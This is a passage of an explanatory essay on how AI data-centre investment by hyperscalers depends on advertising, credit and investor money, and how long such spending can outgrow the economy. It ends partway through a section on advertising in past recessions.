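# AI investment growth and its dependence on the wider economy

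## The argument and the money it concerns

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) means the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, known as frontier labs, train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training a model and running it for customers both take large amounts of computing power ("compute"), which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Most of the spending on those data centres comes from five American companies that analysts call hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. Their yearly investment grew about fivefold between 2023 and 2026. Much of the money came from businesses that predate the AI boom, such as advertising and online retail. Much of the rest came from lenders, shareholders and state investment funds, some of which are financed by oil income.

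One argument about the future of AI starts from that dependence:

1. Frontier AI has advanced on rapidly growing spending.
2. Most of the money comes from outside AI: from the profits of other businesses, from banks and other lenders, from shareholders and from oil-rich states.
3. Those sources need people with incomes to spend and save, and they need working credit markets.
4. Automation by AI may disrupt both.
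5. So AI could undercut its own funding before it can pay its own way.

The argument has no standard statement, though parts of it have appeared separately. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) comes close, describing advertising, consumer and retail businesses that support AI spending while AI products take business from some of them. That worry is narrower, since a chatbot can draw people away from a search engine without putting anyone out of work. A forum writer, DAL, argued in *Finance and AI Timelines* (2025) that AI progress would slow if the cash had to come from the industry's own growth instead of from investors. This covers the second premise but not automation.

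Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supports the first premise in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that developers can apparently spend arbitrary amounts and get continuous, predictable gains, and that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. His company needs such investment, so his view is hardly neutral. He also noted that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. This limits what the argument can show, because a squeeze on funding would mainly delay stronger models, while existing ones could keep getting cheaper and replacing workers.

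### Capital expenditure and free cash flow

Three accounting terms recur in any discussion of this money. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power equipment. Operating cash flow is the cash that a company's business brings in before it invests. Free cash flow is what remains:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure

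Alphabet, for example, had capital expenditure of $132 billion and operating cash flow of $127.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the research firm GlobalData in IT-Online. That left free cash flow of about minus $4.8 billion, compared with a surplus of $48.7 billion a year earlier. A company in that position must borrow, sell shares or draw on reserves. In the third quarter alone, Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and raised $12.4 billion from new shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

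Alphabet still made a profit of about $26 billion in that quarter. The two results are compatible because accountants spread the cost of an asset over its useful life. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of technology companies' investment, reproduces remarks in which Alphabet puts that life at six years for servers and networking equipment. A dollar spent on a server therefore reduces cash by a dollar at once but profit by only about 17 cents a year, so profits can look healthy for some time after cash has become tight.

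The five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure equalled 38 per cent of their operating cash flow in 2020 and 69 per cent in 2025, and their forecasts imply 113 per cent in 2026, according to the Columbia Business School economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). Researchers at ICICI Bank, in NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026), expected 90 per cent in 2026 and 104 per cent in 2027. Above 100 per cent, the group as a whole can no longer pay for its investment from operating cash flow alone. The two estimates differ by only a year on when that happens.

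### How much the companies spend

Capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was about $410 billion in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* count cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). In January 2026, the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, by Fitzgerald's tally. By October, the planned total was between $720 billion and $740 billion, and they had already spent more than $515 billion.

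Forecasts for 2027 differ largely because they cover different companies. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) covers the five hyperscalers and uses company filings. No company had given formal guidance for 2027, so the paper estimates each one's spending from its contracts, leases and stated intentions. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, added CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, in a forecast that ot.gr reported. S&P Global Ratings included SpaceX in research described in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026). The market researcher TrendForce has the widest count, which includes four Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

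| Companies counted | 2025 ($bn) | 2026, planned or forecast ($bn) | 2027, forecast ($bn) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | 410 | 720–740 | about 1,000 | Tom's Hardware for 2025, Fitzgerald for later years |
| Those four and Oracle | 381 | 755 | 1,090 | Wachter and Wachter |
| Those four and Oracle | 416 | 801 | – | Van Nieuwerburgh, in The Irish Times |
| Those four and Oracle | – | 729 | 1,069 | ICICI Bank, in NDTV Profit |
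| The five and CoreWeave | – | 800 | over 1,000 | Moody's, in ot.gr |
| The five and SpaceX | – | – | over 1,300 | S&P, in Gibson |
| The five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | – | 957 | over 1,500 | TrendForce, in Telecompaper |

None of these totals measures spending on AI exactly. Amazon's includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it invested in the third quarter of 2026. But the five-company totals also omit xAI and four smaller data-centre owners, whose spending Wachter and Wachter estimate at about $38 billion in 2025.

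Companies also define capex differently. Some include finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases on credit) and some do not. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* addresses this problem by going back to the filings. How spending is counted can change the totals substantially. In The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026), the company-by-company figures for 2025 add up to $360 billion, but the headline total for the same four companies is $410 billion. Most of the gap probably comes from Microsoft, whose $65 billion entry matches its fiscal year to June 2025 and so misses the second half of the calendar year. The $50 billion gap is small compared with a rise of more than $300 billion in a single year, and every way of counting yields a rise of about that size.

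### Exponential growth and high spending

Spending grows exponentially when it rises by a roughly constant percentage each year, so each year's increase is bigger than the last. If spending starts at S and grows at an annual rate g, it reaches S × (1 + g)^t after t years. Epoch AI found that spending by the five hyperscalers grew 70 per cent a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, doubling about every sixteen months. On that trend, spending would be $770 billion in 2026, close to what the companies now plan. If the trend continued, spending would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $6.4 trillion in 2030.

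The ICICI Bank researchers instead expect spending by the five companies to level off after 2028. They forecast $1.07 trillion in 2027, $1.18 trillion in 2028, $1.17 trillion in 2029 and $1.21 trillion in 2030. JPMorgan also expects total AI investment to level off after reaching $1.4 trillion in 2027, according to ot.gr. Wachter and Wachter's estimates already include a slowdown. Spending rises by $374 billion in 2026 and by $335 billion in 2027, so the growth rate drops from 98 per cent to 44 per cent.

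The difference matters because the argument's first premise concerns growth. Large, steady profits can pay for a large, steady investment programme more or less indefinitely, but a programme that grows by 70 per cent a year needs either profits that grow as fast or a rising share of outside funding. Funding could therefore fail to support continued exponential growth even without a crash.

Forecasts of a plateau deserve some suspicion, however, because forecasters have persistently guessed too low. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reports that analysts had raised their spending estimates for the five companies' 2027 fiscal year by an average of 183 per cent, compared with a usual revision of 33 per cent over the past decade. DAL made a similar misjudgement in an April 2025 post, which called the finances in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid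 AI progress, somewhat unrealistic, partly because the scenario had data-centre investment reaching half a trillion dollars a year within about a year. Four companies then spent more than that in nine months of 2026, though their total includes capital expenditure of all kinds.

### Who pays whom

The money reaches frontier labs and chipmakers by several routes, which the map below shows in simplified form. Private credit here means loans from investment funds and insurers rather than from banks or public bond markets. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate legal entity that borrows to buy data centres or chips and leases them to a technology company. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund.

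| Who pays | Who receives | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Households and businesses | Hyperscalers | Goods, advertising space, software, cloud services |
| Households and businesses | Frontier labs | Subscriptions and metered use of models |
| Frontier labs | Hyperscalers and smaller cloud companies | Compute |
| Shareholders, including sovereign wealth funds | Frontier labs and hyperscalers | Shares |
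| Banks, bond investors and private credit funds | Hyperscalers, property developers, special-purpose vehicles | Interest and repayment |
| Hyperscalers | Developers and special-purpose vehicles | Leased data centres |
| Hyperscalers, developers and special-purpose vehicles | Chipmakers, builders, power suppliers | Chips, buildings, electricity |
| Chipmakers and hyperscalers | Frontier labs | Shares, and often a customer |

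Hyperscalers are in the middle of the map partly because of their credit. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) explains in *Financing the AI Buildout* that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have supported large infrastructure loans on their own. By buying compute from hyperscalers, they in effect rely on the larger companies' financial strength. Hyperscalers in turn rely on outside capital, which Morgan Stanley estimates will fund more than half of the roughly $2.9 trillion they need for additional compute over 2025–2028 (cited in Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026).

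The map contains loops, which make the second premise harder to check. Suppose a frontier lab sells shares for a billion dollars and spends the proceeds on compute. The hyperscaler records a billion dollars of cloud revenue and uses it to buy chips, and the chipmaker records a billion dollars of sales. Both companies now report booming AI business, but all the money came from the investor. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks this describes much of the industry. In Fortune (2026), he argued that the profits of chipmakers and other suppliers are real, but that loss-making companies pay for them with capital they have raised rather than revenue from final customers.

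Jessica Wachter, one of the two economists behind the filings-based estimates, is less worried. She told Barron's, in the article that Mint carried, that revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are customers of the hyperscalers, shows that people will pay for AI. Slok and Wachter are addressing different points, and both can be right if the labs' sales grow quickly but still fall short of their costs.

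Search advertising and related sales brought in $63 billion of Alphabet's $128 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its cloud division brought in $31 billion, about twice as much as a year before, and demand for AI was one of the main reasons for the increase. So the second premise holds for Alphabet today, though its income from AI is growing much faster than the rest.

### Three ways the money could stop

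In the first case, AI disappoints and investors withdraw. The economist Servaas Storm (2025) predicts that a planned $5 trillion of data-centre investment over 2026–2030 will not pay off, that AI companies will borrow on a huge scale to cover the gap, and that the bubble will burst. This case tests the second premise, that AI depends on outside money. If labs and data centres could cover their costs with revenue from customers, a loss of investor confidence would hurt share prices, but most construction would continue.

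Debt makes a loss of confidence more dangerous. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*, a University of Chicago paper, argues that a growing part of the industry's borrowing depends on long-term contracts and expected income, so doubts about those contracts can lower valuations and reduce the credit available. Doubt does not stop the spending immediately, though. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in October 2026, after reporting slower growth in search advertising and keeping its investment plan unchanged.

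The second case is a recession with causes unrelated to AI. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* lists war, pandemic and political instability among the shocks that could cause markets to fall. Advertisers would cut their budgets, shoppers would buy less and lenders would grow cautious, even if AI models kept improving on schedule. This case tests the third premise, that the sources of funding depend on household incomes and working credit markets. Past recessions can provide evidence about this case, but not about a world with mass automation.

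In the third case, which is the argument's main concern, AI succeeds and displaces workers quickly. *Seven Feedback Loops*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, traces the sequence from job losses to lower consumer income, lower company revenue and a further round of cost-cutting with AI. As evidence that this loop is already running, it cites the 40 per cent of employers who plan to reduce their workforce because of AI. Employers' plans are weak evidence, since the loop requires total spending to fall, and workers who lose one job may find another. Speed matters because workers need time to find new jobs. This case tests the fourth premise. It also casts doubt on the second, because AI that can do the work of millions of people should earn a great deal, so the industry might stop needing outside money just as that money runs out.

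Only the third case would support the argument. A crash of the first kind, caused by AI earning too little, would also leave half-built data centres and unpaid loans, which could easily be mistaken for proof that AI had destroyed its own funding. AI sales and employment should help to distinguish the cases. If AI disappoints, its sales fall short while employment holds up, at least until the crash spreads. An ordinary recession weakens both. In rapid displacement, AI sales would grow fast while employment and wages fell.

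## How long spending can outgrow the economy

Spending that grows faster than the economy takes a rising share of it, and that share cannot exceed 100 per cent. AI investment will therefore have to slow to the economy's growth rate at some point, even if AI is profitable and puts nobody out of work. How soon this happens depends on today's share, the highest share the economy could support, and how much faster spending grows than the economy.

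### The arithmetic of a rising share

Let s_0 be AI spending today as a share of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year), and s_max the highest share it can reach. Spending grows at a yearly rate g and GDP at a yearly rate n, both in current dollars. After t years the share is

s_0 × ((1 + g) / (1 + n))^t

Setting that equal to s_max and solving for t gives the time left:

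t = ln(s_max / s_0) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + n))

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, which is 80 per cent more than in 2025 and about 2.3 per cent of US GDP. If their spending keeps growing by 80 per cent a year and GDP grows by 5 per cent, that share rises by a factor of 1.80/1.05, or 1.71, each year. It reaches 5 per cent of GDP after 1.4 years and 20 per cent after 4.0 years.

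Each ceiling has a reason behind it, though neither is a law of economics. Investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at between 2 and 5 per cent of GDP, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The higher ceiling, 20 per cent, is close to a physical limit. Martens's *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (2024) cites an International Monetary Fund forecast that investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories, will make up about 27 per cent of world GDP. AI would take three quarters of that, unless people consumed much less so that total investment could rise.

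Spending can outgrow the economy for much longer if it grows more slowly. The second row below uses the growth rate that Wachter and Wachter estimate for the five hyperscalers in 2027.

| Yearly growth of spending | Years to reach 5% of GDP | Years to reach 20% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 44% | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 5.8 | 16.2 |
| 10% | 16.7 | 46.5 |

Raising the ceiling adds much less time. At 80 per cent growth, a rise in the limit from 20 to 40 per cent of GDP adds only 1.3 years, so the recent pace almost certainly has to end by about 2030, with or without mass automation. A slowdown in 2028 or 2029 would therefore be no evidence for the argument that AI could undercut its own funding, because one is expected from the arithmetic alone.

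### What share AI takes today

The starting share of 2.3 per cent is worldwide spending divided by the GDP of one country. A better measure would use spending and GDP from the same place.

Goldman Sachs started from the roughly $800 billion that analysts expected US hyperscalers to spend in 2026. Its economists subtracted what those companies had spent in 2022, because they judged that nearly all the growth since then had gone to AI. They added private and foreign companies, left out finance leases where they could, and used the locations of announced projects to divide the total between countries. The result was about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. The usual hyperscaler total therefore understates AI spending worldwide and overstates it in the United States, by about $200 billion in each case. On this measure, AI spending equals 1.8 per cent of US GDP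 in 2026, 2.5 per cent in 2027 and 2.8 per cent in 2028. The shares of world GDP for those years are 0.9, 1.3 and 1.4 per cent.

*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a much lower figure of about 0.8 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure was about 1.5 per cent, compared with an average of 0.7 per cent in 2015–2022. Epoch AI bases the 0.8 per cent estimate mostly on national statistics. It is the sum of business spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend, data-centre construction, and Epoch AI's own estimate for networking equipment.

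Timing explains a little of the gap, since spending rose during 2026, but most of it probably comes from the data. Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman's economists think official investment statistics undercount semiconductors. A measure built on those statistics would undercount them too. Goldman's figure relies on company announcements about where they build, and its economists concede that some of their assumptions are hard to verify. However, they got similar totals when they checked the result against suppliers' profits and against government and trade data.

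Wider definitions give higher shares. In November, Goldman forecast that yearly spending on AI-related hardware and intellectual property would pass $900 billion by the end of 2026 and reach $1.4 trillion, nearly 4 per cent of the US economy, by the end of 2027. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* reaches about 3.5 per cent by counting data centres, computers and all software, much of which is unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares worldwide AI capital expenditure of nearly $1 trillion with US GDP and gets about 3 per cent.

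The choice between these figures affects the result less than it might seem, because the formula takes the logarithm of the starting share. The table below applies 80 per cent growth to several of these shares.

| Starting point | Share | Years to 5% | Years to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the US, Epoch AI | 0.8% | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| World investment and world GDP, Goldman Sachs | 0.9% | 3.2 | 5.8 |
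| Investment in the US, Goldman Sachs | 1.8% | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Four companies' worldwide spending and US GDP | 2.3% | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| World investment and US GDP, Epoch AI | 3.0% | 0.9 | 3.5 |

If the starting share is Epoch AI's 0.8 per cent instead of 2.3 per cent, spending reaches each ceiling only two years later. The share has also risen quickly. In October 2025, Goldman still put AI capital expenditure below 1 per cent of US GDP (investingLive, 2025).

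### Forecasts that the growth will end

In October 2024, Martens, an economist at the Brussels research institute Bruegel, described how growing AI investment would exceed what the economy could support. The cost of training a frontier model had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2016. If that trend continued, a single model would cost $60 billion to train by 2030 and nearly $6 trillion by 2035. Computing infrastructure costs about ten times as much as one training run, and Martens assumed that at least five companies would each build their own. On those assumptions, total investment would reach $2.5 trillion in 2030 and $250 trillion, or 160 per cent of world GDP, in 2035.

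The paper gives the 2030 figure of $2.5 trillion as 7 per cent of world GDP, which looks like a mistake. It forecasts world GDP of $143 trillion that year, so $2.5 trillion would be about 1.7 per cent. It would be 7 per cent of all investment. The correction delays the crisis by a year or two but does not change the conclusion, because a quantity that grows 2.5-fold a year goes from 1.7 to 100 per cent in less than five years.

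Martens also estimated the point at which AI investment would stop paying for itself. Suppose companies invest $1 trillion in AI, and this raises productivity by 3 per cent in nine tenths of the economy. If AI companies captured half the gain, they would need an economy of more than $70 trillion to earn the money back within a year, roughly the size of all advanced economies combined. Martens therefore called $1 trillion a credible choke point. By Goldman's count, the world reached that level in 2026 without hitting such a limit. One weakness of the calculation is that it counts only one year's gain, while productivity gains can last for many years.

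Banks now forecast a gentler end to this growth. JPMorgan expects spending to nearly double in 2027 and then level off at $1.4 trillion a year from 2028, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*. The bank's strategists expect that in one quarter of late 2027 or early 2028, companies will plan essentially no increase in spending for the following quarter. They also expect data centres to cost $7 trillion over 2027–2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year, which is consistent with a long plateau.

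On such a path, spending never reaches 5 per cent of GDP. If worldwide spending is again compared with US GDP, $1.4 trillion would be about 4.1 per cent in 2027. With spending flat and GDP growing by 5 per cent a year, the share would fall to about 3.4 per cent by 2031.

Other forecasters expect a smaller jump in 2027 or a later peak. Bloomberg reports that the research firm Entext expects growth of around 25 per cent in 2027, while Goldman expects hyperscalers' AI spending to rise by 50 per cent. Goldman has also raised its estimate of global AI investment to $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Goldman expects AI investment's share of GDP to rise fastest in the first half of 2027. In all these forecasts, growth slows within about two years, but the exact date is open to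 doubt because analysts have tended to guess too low.

### How frontier labs can outgrow the total

A plateau in total spending would not necessarily affect the frontier labs immediately, because they use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of it at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent. Even with xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably under half. The rest goes to cloud services, smaller developers' models and older uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram.

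Labs can therefore grow by taking compute from other users. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI had built for its own models, and part of a second data centre. The first site gave Anthropic the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips without requiring any new chips.

The formula for the share of GDP also applies to shares of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled each year. If two labs together start with 20 per cent of the stock and both sides keep growing at those rates, the labs' share rises by a factor of 4/3 each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 per cent within five. The room for such growth would run out sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expanded as fast.

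Once no more computing power can be reallocated to the labs, their supply can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips, and considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy. While reallocation continues, it can hide a slowdown, since the most capable models could keep improving at the old pace for several years after total spending begins to level off.

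### Longer lead times

Larger projects also take longer to build. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated the lead time (the delay between planning a project and using it) for each scale of investment. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and a data centre costing several billion dollars takes one to two years. An investment of $300 billion might need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time.

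Lead times slow growth because investors usually pay for one expansion, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next. If each round multiplies compute by ten, compute grows tenfold a year when a round takes one year, but only about 3.2-fold a year when it takes two, even if investors are just as willing to spend. Epoch AI estimates that this effect would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

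The essay expected a slowdown soon, but the evidence so far is against it. It projected that OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, later testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. Companies have also found ways to build faster. xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the more usual one to two years. Investors who trust forecasts of what larger models can do may also not wait for each round of spending to pay off before funding the next.

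Long lead times can also keep spending up after enthusiasm fades. JPMorgan's strategists told clients that much of the building planned for 2027 is already funded, so that "funding in 2027 is really for 2028". A loss of confidence in 2027 might therefore not slow the addition of new compute until a year or more later.

### What slower spending does to AI progress

Even when spending on AI chips is flat, it buys more compute each year because the chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the compute a dollar buys rises by about 30 per cent a year, and that companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024. If installations had grown 2.7-fold a year for some years before spending stopped growing, and no chips wore out, the total stock of compute would grow by 82 per cent in the first year of flat spending, 58 per cent in the second and 48 per cent in the third. After four years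 the stock would be six times as large, compared with 53 times if the earlier growth had continued.

AI is unusual because its models improve when developers use more compute, and the price of compute falls much faster than the economy grows. Most technologies grow with the economy once they have reached most of their customers, but a mature AI industry could keep improving at the pace of its hardware. That pace is much slower than AI's recent rate of improvement, and it depends on supplies other than processors. A Federal Reserve (2026) note describes high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as an increasingly binding constraint. Samsung and SK Hynix dominate its production.

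Better algorithms are the other source of progress, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured these gains in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty, which let them compare models that never took the same test. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The paper estimates algorithmic gains of about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

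Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms even more weight. He wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Spending on ever larger training runs thus seems less essential than the argument's first premise suggests. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

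How much a funding slowdown would hurt turns on that last point. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out the consequences if research depends on compute alone. They measured ability by time horizon: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

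dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each take a fixed part of a lab's research compute, everything then moves in step with the total:

growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of (E + C)

where c is a constant. Halving the growth of research compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Algorithms offer no escape in this model, since their progress slows as well.

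Whitfill and colleagues applied the result to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds at them 80 per cent of the time would be delayed by seven years. Progress would slow more if spending stopped growing. Compute and time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, so if spending stayed flat and compute eventually doubled only every 2.6 years, the time horizon would also take about 2.6 years to double.

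Experiments give some support to one part of the model. Within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the time horizon rose with training compute in roughly the way the theory requires. But two families are a small sample, and the experiments did not test whether compute alone limits research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines that question more directly by cataloguing 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The compute needed to develop the more demanding innovations doubled each year. Under flat spending, a lab's stock of compute would grow more slowly than that, so the ideas that need the most compute would gradually move out of reach, while less demanding ones would remain feasible.

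Newer evidence counts against the assumption that only compute matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI had sped up the research. Its estimate of the speedup is rough, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* in the newsletter thezvi. Progress on messier tasks may have sped up less.

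AI systems that do research also need compute, so a lab short of money would have to choose between running more of them and giving them more compute for experiments. But if they can find better algorithms with the chips already installed, the delays Whitfill and colleagues calculated are too long.

### Whether faster economic growth lifts the ceiling

If AI keeps improving, it might also enlarge the economy that pays for it. If GDP grew as fast as AI spending, AI's share of GDP would stay constant and the growth could continue. The same formula shows how much faster the economy would have to grow. The table starts with AI spending at 2.3 per cent of GDP and keeps spending growth at 80 per cent.

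| Yearly growth of GDP | Years until AI spending reaches 20% of GDP |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 4.4 |
| 30% | 6.6 |
| 45% | 10.0 |

Even growth of 10 per cent a year, far more than rich countries expect, would postpone the ceiling by less than five months. White House economists have collected estimates of AI's effect, from single-digit increases in GDP to a 20 per cent gain in productivity within a decade, according to AI News. Spread over ten years, the 20 per cent gain would add less than two percentage points to yearly growth and postpone the ceiling by about two months. In their extreme scenarios, AI replaces human labour and GDP grows by more than 45 per cent. If that were a yearly rate, the ceiling would be ten years away, but only if such growth began almost at once.

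Productivity tends to respond late to new technology, so companies pay for data centres years before most of the gain arrives. Martens cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson on what they call the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a new technology first spend heavily on reorganising their work, so measured productivity dips before it rises.

The share is a ratio of dollar amounts, so n has to include inflation. This can make falling prices a problem, because AI that made services much cheaper could raise real output while total spending hardly moved. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, expects AI to push prices down in the long run, according to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan CEO Sees Hyperscaler Spending Hitting $1 Trillion Next Year*. Cheaper construction and chips would ease the problem, since the same share of GDP would buy more compute.

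In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus tested whether information technology was on course to cause runaway growth. According to Martens, he looked for a rising share of capital in US GDP and a rising share of information capital within total capital. Both were rising, but so slowly that any great acceleration was at least a century away. His data predate generative AI, and spending on computing has since risen much faster. But higher spending brings that acceleration closer only if the new capital produces enough to justify its cost, which the test cannot show in advance.

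Faster economic growth makes far more difference once growth in AI spending has slowed. If spending grew by 25 per cent a year, as Entext forecasts, it would reach 20 per cent of GDP in about 12 years if the economy grew by 5 per cent a year, and in about 17 years if it grew by 10 per cent. An economy enlarged by AI could therefore support a long, moderate expansion, but it would have to change almost immediately to support spending that nearly doubles every year.

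## Money from advertising and other existing businesses

Hyperscalers can run short of their own cash long before AI investment reaches a fifth of the economy. Advertising is the largest source of that cash at Alphabet and Meta, and it depends on people having money to spend.

### From a purchase to a data centre

Suppose a household buys a $100 pair of shoes from an online shop that spends a tenth of its sales on Google advertisements. Alphabet receives $10. Its revenue was $357.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Operating cash flow in that period was 35.6 per cent of revenue, so Alphabet has $3.56 of the $10 left after paying its staff, partners and taxes. Its capital expenditure on data centres and equipment was equivalent to $3.69, so it had to find the other 13 cents elsewhere. In the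 third quarter, Meta had $5.08 of operating cash flow and $5.40 of capital expenditure for every $10 of revenue.

An advertiser such as a shop bases its bid for a click on what it expects to earn from it. If the shop makes $20 on each sale and one click in 20 leads to a sale, a click is worth at most $1. If customers become poorer and only one click in 25 leads to a sale, that maximum falls to 80 cents. Google and Meta sell most of their advertising through continuous auctions, so lower bids can reduce their revenue within days.

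### What each company sells

The companies vary widely in how much they depend on advertising. The table gives revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's smaller items come from TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, Amazon's advertising figure from Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), and Microsoft's product figures from ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %*.

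| Company | Revenue ($bn) | Advertising ($bn) | Advertising share | Largest other sources ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 127.6 | 82.0 | 64% | Cloud 30.7; subscriptions, platforms and devices 14.3 |
| Meta | 64.6 | about 63 | about 97% | – |
| Amazon | 201.9 | 19.6 | 10% | Retail, subscriptions and other 136.3; cloud 46.0 |
| Microsoft | 92.3 | 6.6 | 7% | Azure cloud 33.2; Microsoft 365 subscriptions 27.8 |

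Meta's advertising figure is an estimate. Advertising made up about 98 per cent of its revenue a year earlier, and Meta (2026) reported that it had since shown 10 per cent more advertisements at a 14 per cent higher average price. Oracle, the fifth hyperscaler, closed its advertising business in 2024 and relies on cloud services and business software for its revenue.

Amazon depends on advertising more than its 10 per cent share suggests. Amazon (2026) reported a combined operating profit of $10.3 billion from its North American and international segments, which include its shops and advertising. The company does not report advertising profit separately, but if more than about 52 cents of each dollar of advertising revenue was profit, the rest of those two segments lost money overall. The cloud division made $17.8 billion, or 63 per cent of the company's operating profit, so Amazon's investment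 depends mainly on what other businesses spend on computing.

A fall in advertising would do Microsoft little harm, but the company charges for much of its office software per user. If AI replaced office workers, their employers would need fewer subscriptions to Microsoft 365, which brings in 30 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. To make up for the lost revenue, Microsoft would have to earn at least as much from the AI that did the work.

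### Advertising in past downturns

Advertising spending has usually fallen in recessions, but the companies that now pay for data centres have mostly avoided these declines. In the table below, the totals for all advertising come from the forecaster Robert Coen for 2001, the research firm Kantar for 2009 and the media company Magna for later years. The internet figures come from the yearly survey by the Interactive Advertising Bureau and PwC, and the company figures come from annual reports.

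| Year | All advertising | US internet advertising | Company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
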